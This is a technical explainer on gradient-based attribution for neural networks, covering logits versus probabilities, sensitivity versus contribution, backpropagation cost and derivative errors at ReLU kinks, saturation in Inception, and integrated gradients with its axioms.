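# Gradient-based attribution of a model's scalar output, and what kinks and saturation keep it from showing

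## What a gradient says about a single score

Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives to explain a machine-learning model's output. The user picks one number that the model computes, called the scalar output, and the method returns an attribution, a list of numbers meant to express how much each input feature or internal component matters to that output. Researchers first developed these methods for risk models and image classifiers and now also apply them to language models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), for instance, uses one to find the words in a prompt that lead a chatbot to refuse it.

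### Choosing the number

In an image classifier, the scalar output is usually a logit, the raw score the network computes for one class before converting its scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network that computes 1,000 logits for each photograph, one per class. A risk model's output may already be a single number. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier on chemical compounds described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Their scalar output was the predicted probability that a compound causes mutations in DNA.

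Choosing a score is harder for chatbots, because no single output of the network represents refusal. One option is the log-odds of refusing, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a refusal. This can be estimated as the probability that the reply's first token (a word or piece of a word) is one that typically opens a refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead uses the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't", which accounts for about 88% of the refusals in its evaluation data. An attribution computed from that number explains the tendency to open with "I can't", which is close to, but not the same as, refusing.

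Gradient-based attribution requires reducing the model's behaviour to one number, because a derivative is the rate of change of one quantity with respect to another. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a network with 1,000 logits has about 150 million partial derivatives at any one image, which form a table with one row per class. Each row is a candidate explanation. To get a single ranking of pixels, someone has to pick a row or a way of combining rows. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines an attribution only with respect to one target output.

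A user who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "dog" can differentiate either the logit for "dog" or its probability, and the attributions may differ. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1, by the rule p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit when they generated images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted images that depended on the class in question.

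Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a serious problem with that choice. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of the added function, which can be anything. Suppose two classes have logits 2x and x. Subtracting 5x from both gives −3x and −4x. The probability of the first class still rises with x exactly as before, but the slope of its logit has gone from 2 to −3. The difference between the two logits, which for two classes is the log-odds, has slope 1 in both versions.

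A single logit has no fixed meaning apart from the other logits. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradients of ordinary trained networks still look orderly. They conjecture that this order reflects what the network has learned about the distribution of images, and not only how it distinguishes the classes.

Using probabilities removes this ambiguity but creates another problem. For two classes, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p). The multiplier is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so when the model is confident, the probability gradient is small for every feature. The ranking of features stays the same with two classes, but it can change with more, because the probability's gradient then mixes the gradients of all the logits. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, therefore recommend using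 logits for confident predictions and subtracting from each weight leading into a logit its average over all the classes, so that a feature that pushes every class equally receives zero. This seems the best compromise for a classifier with many classes, though practice is mixed. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), attribution methods generally fail to distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities as targets, and the measured performance of gradient-based methods fluctuates considerably between the two.

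### Sensitivity and contribution

Once the scalar output s is fixed, its gradient at an input x is the list of partial derivatives ∂s/∂x₁, ∂s/∂x₂ and so on. Each is the rate at which s changes when one feature moves by a very small amount and the others stay put. For a small change d in the input,

s(x + d) ≈ s(x) + Σᵢ (∂s/∂xᵢ) dᵢ.

Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

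The oldest attribution method is the gradient itself. Baehrens and colleagues proposed it as an "explanation vector" for a single prediction. The sign of each entry indicates whether raising that feature would raise or lower the predicted probability, and the size indicates how strongly. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks. They took the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map.

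Early evidence that such gradients track real effects came from Baehrens and colleagues, who ranked their 142 substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to promote mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, while five known to counteract mutations had a mean rank of 138. Because these are averages over thousands of compounds, they don't show how far to trust the gradient for any one compound.

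The second attribution, gradient times input, multiplies each partial derivative by the current value of its feature to give xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues used it because it gave visibly cleaner maps than the gradient alone, and they interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug linear models routinely inspect the same product, each coefficient times its feature value.

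The two attributions can disagree completely, even for a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a score is

s = 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The gradient and gradient times input rank the two features differently, and both rankings are correct. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes with a feature at the current input. It ranks a first because a small increase in a moves the score three times as much as an equal increase in b. Gradient times input measures contribution, which is the share of the output credited to a feature. It ranks b first because b supplies 2 of the 2.3 points in the score.

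Ancona and colleagues make the same point with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the model predicts $115,000. The coefficients show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, even though the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted total and the second only $10,000. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, draw the same contrast for images between asking "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?"

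Whether a person needs sensitivity or contribution depends on what they intend to do. Ancona and colleagues hold that people usually want an explanation to show contribution. That is plausible for an auditor reviewing a past decision. The chemists whom Baehrens and colleagues had in mind wanted to modify a compound to make it less harmful, so sensitivity is the more natural quantity for them.

Measuring contribution, unlike measuring sensitivity, requires choosing a reference input to compare against. This input is called the baseline, and common choices are a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by analogy with blame, since people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, and what zero means depends on the units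 of the data.

In the example, suppose we replace b with b′ = b − 2. The score becomes 3a + b′ + 2. Since b′ is currently 0, its gradient times input is 0, whereas b's was 2. The model's predictions are unchanged, and the gradient is still (3, 1). *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this effect on networks that classify handwritten digits. One network took pixels coded from 0 to 1, and an equivalent network took the same pixels coded from −1 to 0. The two networks had identical gradients but different gradient-times-input maps.

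The plain gradient has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the units of each feature. If someone measures feature a in units one-tenth the size, its value becomes 1 and its coefficient 0.3. Feature b then ranks first by the gradient as well, while the product for a stays at 0.3. Comparing sensitivities across features therefore makes sense only if their units are in some way comparable. Pixels meet that condition more or less automatically, but a user has to put features such as age and income on a common scale first, as Baehrens and colleagues did by normalising their features with the mean and variance of the training data.

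### When the model is not linear

In a linear model, each feature's slope is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by the feature's value gives that feature's exact contribution. Neural networks lose this property once they include a nonlinear step. The most common one is the ReLU, the function max(0, t), which is flat for negative t and has slope 1 for positive t. At t = 0 it has a kink, a point where a continuous function changes slope abruptly and so has no derivative.

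One ReLU is enough to spoil the example. Let the score stop rising at 2:

s = 2 − ReLU(2 − 3a − b),

which is the smaller of 3a + b and 2. At a = 0.1 and b = 2 the sum is 2.3, above the cap, so the score is 2 and the gradient is (0, 0). This is saturation: the output barely responds, or here does not respond at all, to small further changes. As an account of sensitivity the zeros are correct. As an account of contribution they are useless, because gradient times input is also (0, 0), while the score at the zero baseline is 0 and the two features have plainly raised it to 2 between them.

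Removing the features one at a time does not account for the whole score either. Setting a to zero leaves the score at 2, and setting b to zero lowers it to 0.3, so the drops are 0 and 1.7, which do not add up to 2. Integrated gradients, an attribution that averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, is one attempt to do better.

Gradient times input can fail even when the model has no flat region or kink. If s = ab at the same input (a = 0.1, b = 2), the score is 0.2 and the gradient is (2, 0.1). Gradient times input then credits 0.2 to each feature, for a total of 0.4, twice the score. The slope for each feature depends on the other feature's value, so the gradient changes as the input moves. This change is called curvature, and a first-order estimate leaves it out.

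Montavon and colleagues show that the products do sum exactly to the output in a ReLU network with no bias terms (the constants that layers normally add), but most networks have biases. Ancona and colleagues prove a more general limit for gradient times input, integrated gradients and three other attribution methods. Only if the model behaves linearly do the attributions for every group of features, whatever its size, sum to the change in output when that whole group is set to zero. Intuitively, one number per feature cannot record how features act together. In their experiments, all the methods agreed on a shallow network that classified film reviews and behaved close to linearly. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

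The gradient describes how the score changes very close to one input, but not how far from that input the description holds. This narrow focus is sometimes useful. Epoxides are groups of atoms that generally make compounds mutagenic. Baehrens and colleagues found that the gradients for epoxides were slightly negative in almost all steroids that contained them, but positive in almost all other compounds that did. Toxicologists had already established that epoxides don't have this mutagenic effect in steroids, and a single importance score for the whole model would have hidden this exception.

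The same paper describes a case where this narrowness is a problem. Three clusters of points lie along a line, and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours, so position along the line determines the class. But the probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so its gradient there is zero in every direction. Second derivatives can recover which coordinate matters, but not a direction along it, since moving either way lowers the probability. Baehrens and colleagues concede that this remedy also fails where the probability is completely flat.

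Trained networks have these problems on a larger scale. The output can be flat at exactly the inputs that the model classifies most confidently. A network with many ReLUs has many kinks, and its gradient can jump between two inputs that no person could tell apart. Curvature makes a first-order estimate less accurate as the change in the input grows. Some inputs also cannot vary continuously. A prompt either contains a word or does not, and the substructures in the mutagenicity data were counts. A positive gradient for epoxides describes the effect of adding a small fraction of an epoxide group, but a chemist can only add a whole one.

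## The cost of a gradient in a network built from ReLUs

For a program made of ordinary arithmetic and ReLUs, computing one scalar output together with all its partial derivatives takes at most about five times as much arithmetic as computing the output alone. This holds whether the input has two features or 150,000, which largely explains why researchers use gradients for attribution in large networks. The method can fail at a ReLU's kink, where its argument is exactly zero. The software must still assign a slope there, and the derivative it returns for the whole program can be wrong.

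### Backpropagation on a four-step program

A computer evaluates the score s = b · ReLU(3a + b) at a = 1 and b = 2 in four elementary steps. This evaluation is called the forward pass. At each step, the computer also records the local derivatives, which are the derivatives of that step's result with respect to its inputs.

| Step | Value | Local derivatives | Derivative of s with respect to the value |
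|---|---|---|---|
| u = 3a | 3 | 3 for a | 2 |
| v = u + b | 5 | 1 for u, 1 for b | 2 |
| r = ReLU(v) | 5 | 1 for v | 2 |
| s = b · r | 10 | 5 for b, 2 for r | 1 |

The backward pass fills in the last column from the bottom up, starting with the derivative of s with respect to itself, which is 1. Multiplying by the local derivatives of the last step gives 2 for r and an initial 5 for b. The ReLU has slope 1 here, so v also gets 2. The addition then gives 2 to u and adds 2 to b, bringing b's total to 7. The first step gives 2 × 3 = 6 for a, so the gradient is (6, 7). Differentiating the formula for the score gives the same result. While 3a + b is positive, the score equals 3ab + b², whose derivatives are 3b = 6 and 3a + 2b = 7.

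The feature b affects the score through two paths, and the backward pass adds their contributions to the gradient. The ReLU passes gradient back only when its input is positive. At a = −1, the sum v is −1, so the ReLU's value and slope are both 0, and the gradient is (0, 0).

The backward pass also produces the derivatives of s with respect to the intermediate values u, v and r. In a neural network, such values are the activations of internal components, so one backward pass gives the gradients needed for attributions to both components and input features.

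### Why the number of inputs drops out

In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved that computing a rational function (one built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions) together with all its partial derivatives takes at most 5 times as many operations as computing the function alone. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, describe this "cheap gradient principle" as central to optimisation. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, because the backward pass goes through each step of the program once and keeps only one number per intermediate value, the derivative of s with respect to that value.

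The backward pass can keep just one number per value because there is only one output. To differentiate all the outputs of a network with 1,000 logits, it would have to keep 1,000 numbers per value, or the user would have to run it 1,000 times. Kakade and Lee note that no cheap gradient principle is known for functions with several outputs. Choosing a single scalar output therefore also limits the computation an explanation requires.

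The alternative to backpropagation (also called reverse mode) is forward mode. It applies the chain rule in the order of the computation, keeping the derivatives of each intermediate value with respect to every input. In the example, v and r both have derivatives (3, 1), and the product rule gives s the pair 2 × (3, 1) + 5 × (0, 1) = (6, 7). This is the same answer backpropagation gives, but with p inputs every step has to handle p derivatives. Forward mode therefore suits functions with few inputs and many outputs. It also works well for computing the slope along one chosen direction. Combined with backpropagation, it gives the curvature along that direction (a Hessian-vector product) without building the full table of second derivatives.

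Baur and Strassen's theorem does not cover ReLUs. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, extended it to programs with kinks. Suppose step i computes gᵢ from nᵢ arguments, and write cost(gᵢ, dᵢ) for the cost of computing gᵢ together with its local derivatives. Backpropagation then costs at most ω times as much as the program, where

ω = maxᵢ [cost(gᵢ, dᵢ) + 2nᵢ · max(cost(+), cost(×))] / cost(gᵢ).

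The factor 2nᵢ counts the one multiplication and one addition that the backward pass does for each argument. If each elementary operation counts as 1, a multiplication takes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 operations, because the local derivatives of b · r are r and b, which the program already has. An addition also takes 5. A ReLU takes 1 + 2 = 3, because it has one argument and the sign check that determines its value also determines its slope. Multiplying by a constant takes 3, an exponential 3, a logarithm 4 and a reciprocal 5. Since none of these takes more than 5, computing the score and its gradient takes at most 5 times as many operations as computing the score alone. The four-step example takes 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 16 operations, compared with 4 for the score alone.

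Kinks therefore don't increase the computation required for a gradient. Bolte and colleagues find that the constant of 5 holds under many other ways of weighting the operations, and that it also covers absolute values and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image). Softmax uses only exponentials, additions, a reciprocal and multiplications, so the bound applies to it too. Their forward-mode formula gives 3p + 1 for an addition or multiplication, which is 451,585 for an image with p = 150,528 inputs.

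These bounds count arithmetic but not memory. A program that computes only the score can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them. Backpropagation has to keep those values, or the local derivatives computed from them, until the backward pass reaches that layer, so its memory use grows with the length of the computation. One layer that turns a 224 by 224 image into 64 feature maps of the same size produces 3,211,264 values, about 13 megabytes at 32 bits each. Software can save memory by storing only some layers' values and recomputing the others during the backward pass, but this takes more arithmetic. Bolte and colleagues' model also leaves out the work of moving data in memory, so five times as many operations need not take five times as long.

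### Counting evaluations for an image and a prompt

Finite differences can estimate a gradient without backpropagation. The method evaluates the model once, then, for each input, changes only that input slightly, evaluates the model again, and divides the change in output by the change in input. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so this takes 150,529 evaluations. If one evaluation takes 10 milliseconds, finite differences take 25 minutes, while backpropagation takes as long as five evaluations, or 50 milliseconds. Finite differences are also only approximate, because curvature distorts the estimate when the change in input is large, and rounding error does when it is very small.

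The comparison is much closer for text, where the natural alternative to a gradient is to remove each token of the prompt in turn and measure how the score changes.

| Input | Method | Cost in evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Image with 150,528 inputs | Finite differences | 150,529 |
| Image with 150,528 inputs | One gradient | up to 5 |
| Prompt of 100 tokens | Removing each token in turn | 101 |
| Prompt of 100 tokens | One gradient | up to 5 |
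| Prompt of 100 tokens | 50 gradients | up to 250 |

The last row matters because some attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, average the gradient over many points. At 5 evaluations per gradient, a method that uses more than 20 gradients takes more compute than removing each token of a 100-token prompt in turn, which needs 101 evaluations. The 5 is a worst case, but 50 gradients would take less compute than those 101 evaluations only if each gradient took about two evaluations or less. At 5 evaluations per gradient, removal takes more compute than 50 gradients once the prompt reaches 250 tokens.

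For short prompts, saving compute is a weak reason to prefer averaged gradients over removing tokens, particularly since removal measures what happens when a token is really absent. It becomes a decisive reason when there are thousands of things to score, such as pixels or the internal components of a large model.

### What the software returns at a kink

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow backpropagate by looking up a derivative rule for each elementary operation. The rule for ReLU has to supply a value at the kink, which researchers write as ReLU′(0). Both libraries use 0.

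This can produce a wrong answer even for a function with no kink. Kakade and Lee write the function t in three ways:

- f₁(t) = t
- f₂(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)
- f₃(t) = 10f₁(t) − 9f₂(t)

The functions f₁(t) = t, f₂(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) and f₃(t) = 10f₁(t) − 9f₂(t) all equal t everywhere, so their true derivative at 0 is 1. The chain rule gives f₂ the derivative 2 × ReLU′(0), which is 0 under the usual convention that ReLU′(0) = 0, and so gives f₃ the derivative 10. PyTorch and TensorFlow returned 1, 0 and 10 for the three functions. The results differ because backpropagation differentiates the program that computes a function, and two programs for the same function can produce different derivatives.

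Choosing a different value for ReLU′(0) doesn't solve the problem. Setting it to 1/2 corrects the derivatives of f₂ and f₃. But ReLU(ReLU(t)) − ReLU(−t) also equals t, and the chain rule gives its derivative at t = 0 as c² + c, where c is ReLU′(0). That equals 1 only when c is about 0.618, which would make the derivative of f₂ wrong again.

At a kink, where the function has no gradient, the standard set of acceptable substitutes is the Clarke subdifferential. It contains the limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching the kink, along with every weighted average of those limits. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke subdifferential is the interval from 0 to 1, which includes the libraries' choice of 0.

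The chain rule can combine valid subgradients of individual ReLUs into a value that is not a valid subgradient of the whole function. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, give the example ReLU(t) − ½ReLU(−t). Its slope is ½ to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at 0 is the interval from ½ to 1. Backpropagation returns 0 there if it takes the derivative of ReLU at 0 to be 0. The feature would then get an attribution of 0, as if it were irrelevant, although the output changes with it on both sides of 0.

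Kakade and Lee's remedy takes at most 6 times as much computation as the function itself. Their algorithm picks a random direction and, at every kink, uses the slope on the side that a small step in that direction would reach. For f₂, a step to the right turns the first ReLU on and the second off, and a step to the left does the reverse. Both give a derivative of 1. The guarantee requires the programmer to write each nonsmooth operation in a way that meets certain conditions. Bolte and colleagues consider these conditions very strong and conjecture that, in general, no computationally efficient method exists for finding a Clarke subgradient (a member of the Clarke subdifferential).

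They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a program made of additions, subtractions and ReLUs is nondifferentiable at a given input, even when all the constants and inputs are −1, 0 or 1. No known algorithm does this in reasonable time for every large program, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Intuitively, the problem is hard because many ReLUs may be at zero together, and their kinks may cancel, as they do in f₂. Finding two different Clarke subgradients, when they exist, is also NP-hard.

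A user computing an attribution can easily check whether any ReLU received an input of exactly zero. If none did, and the program has no other nonsmooth step, the gradient is correct up to rounding. If some did, the user may be unable to tell whether the function itself has a kink there or the kink comes only from how the program computes it.

### Why the errors have measure zero

Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels introduced a looser notion of derivative that describes what backpropagation does compute, in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019). A conservative gradient of a function F assigns to each input x a set of vectors D(x). Along any path γ(t) through the input space (technically, any absolutely continuous one), it has to satisfy

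d/dt F(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t)), at almost every time t.

The rate at which the output changes along the path equals the dot product of the path's velocity and any vector in the set, except on a set of times with total length zero. F must also not be infinitely steep anywhere, and the sets must be nonempty, bounded near each point and closed under limits.

The function f₂ shows why this definition tolerates a wrong answer. Its set at 0 may contain the false derivative 0 alongside the true derivative 1. A path that crosses 0 is there for an instant, which the definition ignores. A path that rests at 0 has zero velocity, so multiplying by 0 or by 1 makes no difference. (For the same reason, integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, still adds up to the right total in exact arithmetic.)

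Combining conservative gradients by the chain rule gives another conservative gradient, which is not generally true of Clarke subdifferentials. Bolte and colleagues show that the output of backpropagation always belongs to a conservative gradient. Bolte and Pauwels had already proved that a conservative gradient equals the ordinary gradient except on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) offers a simpler construction for functions assembled from smooth pieces. It builds a piecewise gradient from the gradients of those pieces and shows that this also satisfies the chain rule.

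In the four-step program, the ReLU is at its kink only where 3a + b = 0. This is a line in the plane of a and b, and a point drawn at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on it. A ReLU's argument can also be zero throughout a region, for instance when its only input is another ReLU that is switched off. But the argument is then constant, so its derivative is zero, and the chain rule multiplies ReLU′(0) by that zero.

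### Kinks at low precision

Computers work with a finite set of numbers, and any finite set has measure zero, so the theorem does not rule out an error at every input a machine can represent. Lee and colleagues construct a program with this flaw. It computes x plus a constant using a pair of ReLUs for each representable number, and at every one of those numbers backpropagation returns the same wrong slope, which the programmer can choose freely.

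That program has no practical use, but rounding also makes exact zeros more common in ordinary networks. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart in the usual 16-bit half-precision format and about 0.0000001 apart in 32-bit. If a ReLU's argument is 1.0003 − 1, the result at 16 bits is exactly 0, because 1.0003 rounds to 1.

Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, ran backpropagation twice on the same network, with ReLU′(0) set to 0 and then to 1. They report that the outputs differed about half the time at 32-bit precision. The difference was systematic at 16 bits and vanished at 64 bits. They count a set of weights as affected if even one training example gives a different result.

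Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, similarly studied max pooling, which has a kink wherever two values tie for the largest. When four values in a patch are equal, the rule in standard libraries gives the first a derivative of 1 and the others 0, while an equally valid rule gives each 0.25. Uniform patches are common in images, for example near the edges, so the choice of rule can affect which pixels a saliency map highlights.

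Boustany compared the two rules on VGG11, an image classifier with 11 weight layers. The gradients differed materially on every mini-batch (a small group of training examples) at 16 bits, on 46.67% of mini-batches at 32 bits, and on none at 64 bits. He excluded differences small enough to be ordinary rounding error, which were far more common. In a smaller network for handwritten digits at 32 bits, 98.78% of the differences were that small, around one part in ten million, and the other 1.22% peaked near 0.001.

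The choice of derivative at a kink seems to have only a slight effect on training. Bertoin and colleagues first reported that networks trained noticeably better with ReLU′(0) = 0 than with other values, but according to Boustany, their 2023 erratum said the influence was considerably less pronounced. Boustany found that no realistic rule for max pooling affected accuracy. Martorella, Ramirez Contreras and Garcia (2023), in *[Re] Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, revisited the ReLU experiments because running networks at lower precision had become more common.

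Training, however, can tolerate gradient errors that would matter in an attribution, because it averages over many examples and steps, while an attribution explains one output at one input. These experiments also concern derivatives with respect to the network's weights, not the input derivatives used to attribute an output to features. An exact zero inside the network can disturb both kinds of derivative, but the frequencies measured for weights may not hold for inputs.

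Lee and colleagues prove that if every neuron has its own bias, backpropagation gives the correct derivatives with respect to weights and biases wherever the network is differentiable in them. They also prove that the share of representable weight settings at which it is not differentiable is at most the number of kinks in the activation functions divided by the number of representable values. For a million ReLUs, this bound is about 0.02% at 32 bits, but at 16 bits, which allow only 65,536 values, it exceeds 100% and so provides no information.

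Adding biases c and d to the earlier example gives ReLU(t + c) − ReLU(−t + d). When both biases are zero, the output at t = 0 has a kink as a function of c, so the theorem's guarantee about ordinary derivatives does not apply there. As a function of the input t, the output is still t, and backpropagation at t = 0 still returns 0 instead of 1.

Recomputing an attribution at 64 bits is a reasonable check, since the material differences disappeared at that precision in both sets of experiments. It takes twice the memory of 32 bits, and it doesn't help with zeros that don't come from rounding. For example, if a ReLU network has no biases, a black image coded as all zeros puts every ReLU exactly at its kink at any precision, and with ReLU′(0) = 0 the gradient is zero for every pixel.

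## An image classifier whose score has levelled off

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this one-ReLU model to show why the gradient at an input is a poor measure of contribution. A large image classifier's score can similarly stop rising long before a photograph reaches full brightness.

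### Inception at a fifth of full brightness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured saturation in Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They multiplied every pixel value in 30 randomly chosen photographs by a factor α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). At each step they recorded the probability of the class that the network ranked first for the original. This probability levelled off for all 30 photographs, even those where its final value was well below 1. For most of them, it levelled off at about α = 0.2.

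A probability cannot exceed 1, so some flattening is unavoidable, but the logits and the activations inside the network levelled off too. In the deepest layer they examined, which has 50,176 neurons, they measured the cosine distance between the activations for the dimmed photograph and those for the original. This distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction, and it was below 0.01 once α exceeded 0.6.

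One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, and the network gave that label a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so they were not needed for the classification. At low values of α, the largest gradients were on the camera itself.

This much saturation is a little surprising in an accurate network, since saturation is known to hinder training. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients for important features vanish only after the network has learned those features well. The extent of saturation also varies between networks. They found it only for α between 0.9 and 1 in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target.

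The score can level off even when individual pixels have large gradients. By the chain rule, the slope of the score with respect to α at the original photograph is Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ, the sum of gradient times input over all pixels. This sum can be near zero because every term is small, or because large positive and negative terms cancel. For the camera's probability, the gradients were nearly zero at high α. But *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for a logit in a later version of Inception, the gradients stayed well above zero after the logit had stopped rising.

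### Saturation at the output and inside the network

Suppose a classifier with two classes computes its log-odds z from two features:

z = 6(1 − ReLU(1 − a)) + b.

At a = 2 and b = 0.9, z is 6.9 and the probability p is 0.999.

| Scalar output | Input | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds z | a = 0.5, b = 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Log-odds z | a = 2, b = 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability p | a = 2, b = 0.9 | 0 | 0.001 |

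The sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into a probability, multiplies the gradients for both features by p(1 − p), here about 0.001. A user can undo this by rescaling. The ReLU inside the network affects only feature a, and it reduces that gradient to 0, which no rescaling can undo. Feature b therefore ranks first, even though a supplies 6 of the 6.9 points of log-odds.

Differentiating the log-odds instead of the probability removes the factor p(1 − p) but not the saturation inside the network. This also applies to Inception, whose logits flattened too.

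### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. The attribution to feature i is its average partial derivative on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, multiplied by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

For f, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the change in input of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose.

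This agreement is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). To prove it, let g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at position t on the path. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. This still holds if the path crosses kinks at isolated points, because single points do not affect an integral.

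In the two-feature classifier, with both features at 0 as the baseline, integrated gradients splits the log-odds of 6.9 into 6 for a and 0.9 for b. Applied to the probability, which rises from 0.5 to 0.999, it gives 0.464 to a and 0.035 to b. Feature a's share is therefore 87% for the log-odds and 93% for the probability. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.001 along the path, so it gives the early part more weight and no longer cancels out. With other numbers, this could reverse the ranking even with two classes. Anyone who reports integrated gradients should therefore say whether they attributed the log-odds or the probability.

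Software replaces the integral with a sum of gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and to add points if the two don't match.

The function f shows why this check is worth doing. With 20 steps, the sample points are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2. Nine of them are below 1, and the tenth is exactly on the kink, where standard libraries set the slope of ReLU to 0. The estimate is therefore 2 × 9/20 = 0.9, which is 10% too low. With 300 steps, the estimate is 0.993.

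The 2016 experiments on Inception compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient in two ways. On 150 photographs, blacking out the highest-ranked 10% of pixels lowered the score more when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients. On 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the object, integrated gradients put a larger share of its attribution inside the box in 82 cases, with an average difference of 8.4%. Neither test is conclusive, as Sundararajan and colleagues say. Blacking out pixels may lower the score merely because the image then looks unlike anything in the training data, and a network may legitimately use the background. Integrated gradients also helped them find a design flaw in a molecule network. Several carbon atoms received the same attribution, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. The network had only one convolution layer, too few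 to tell those atoms apart.

### What the axioms settle

Because such tests can't separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients mainly from axioms, which are properties any attribution method should have.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution |
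| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′) |
| Symmetry | Two features that the function treats interchangeably, with equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions |

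Despite its name, the sensitivity axiom is about contribution relative to the baseline, not the local rate of change. The plain gradient violates this axiom on f. Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms when the gradient exists along almost all of the path.

The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to do so. The argument was that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry.

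Both steps needed correcting. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first to Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing a project's cost among its participants. The theorem assumes that a participant's demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, since a feature can lower the output. Once negative attributions are allowed, the four axioms also permit paths that double back.

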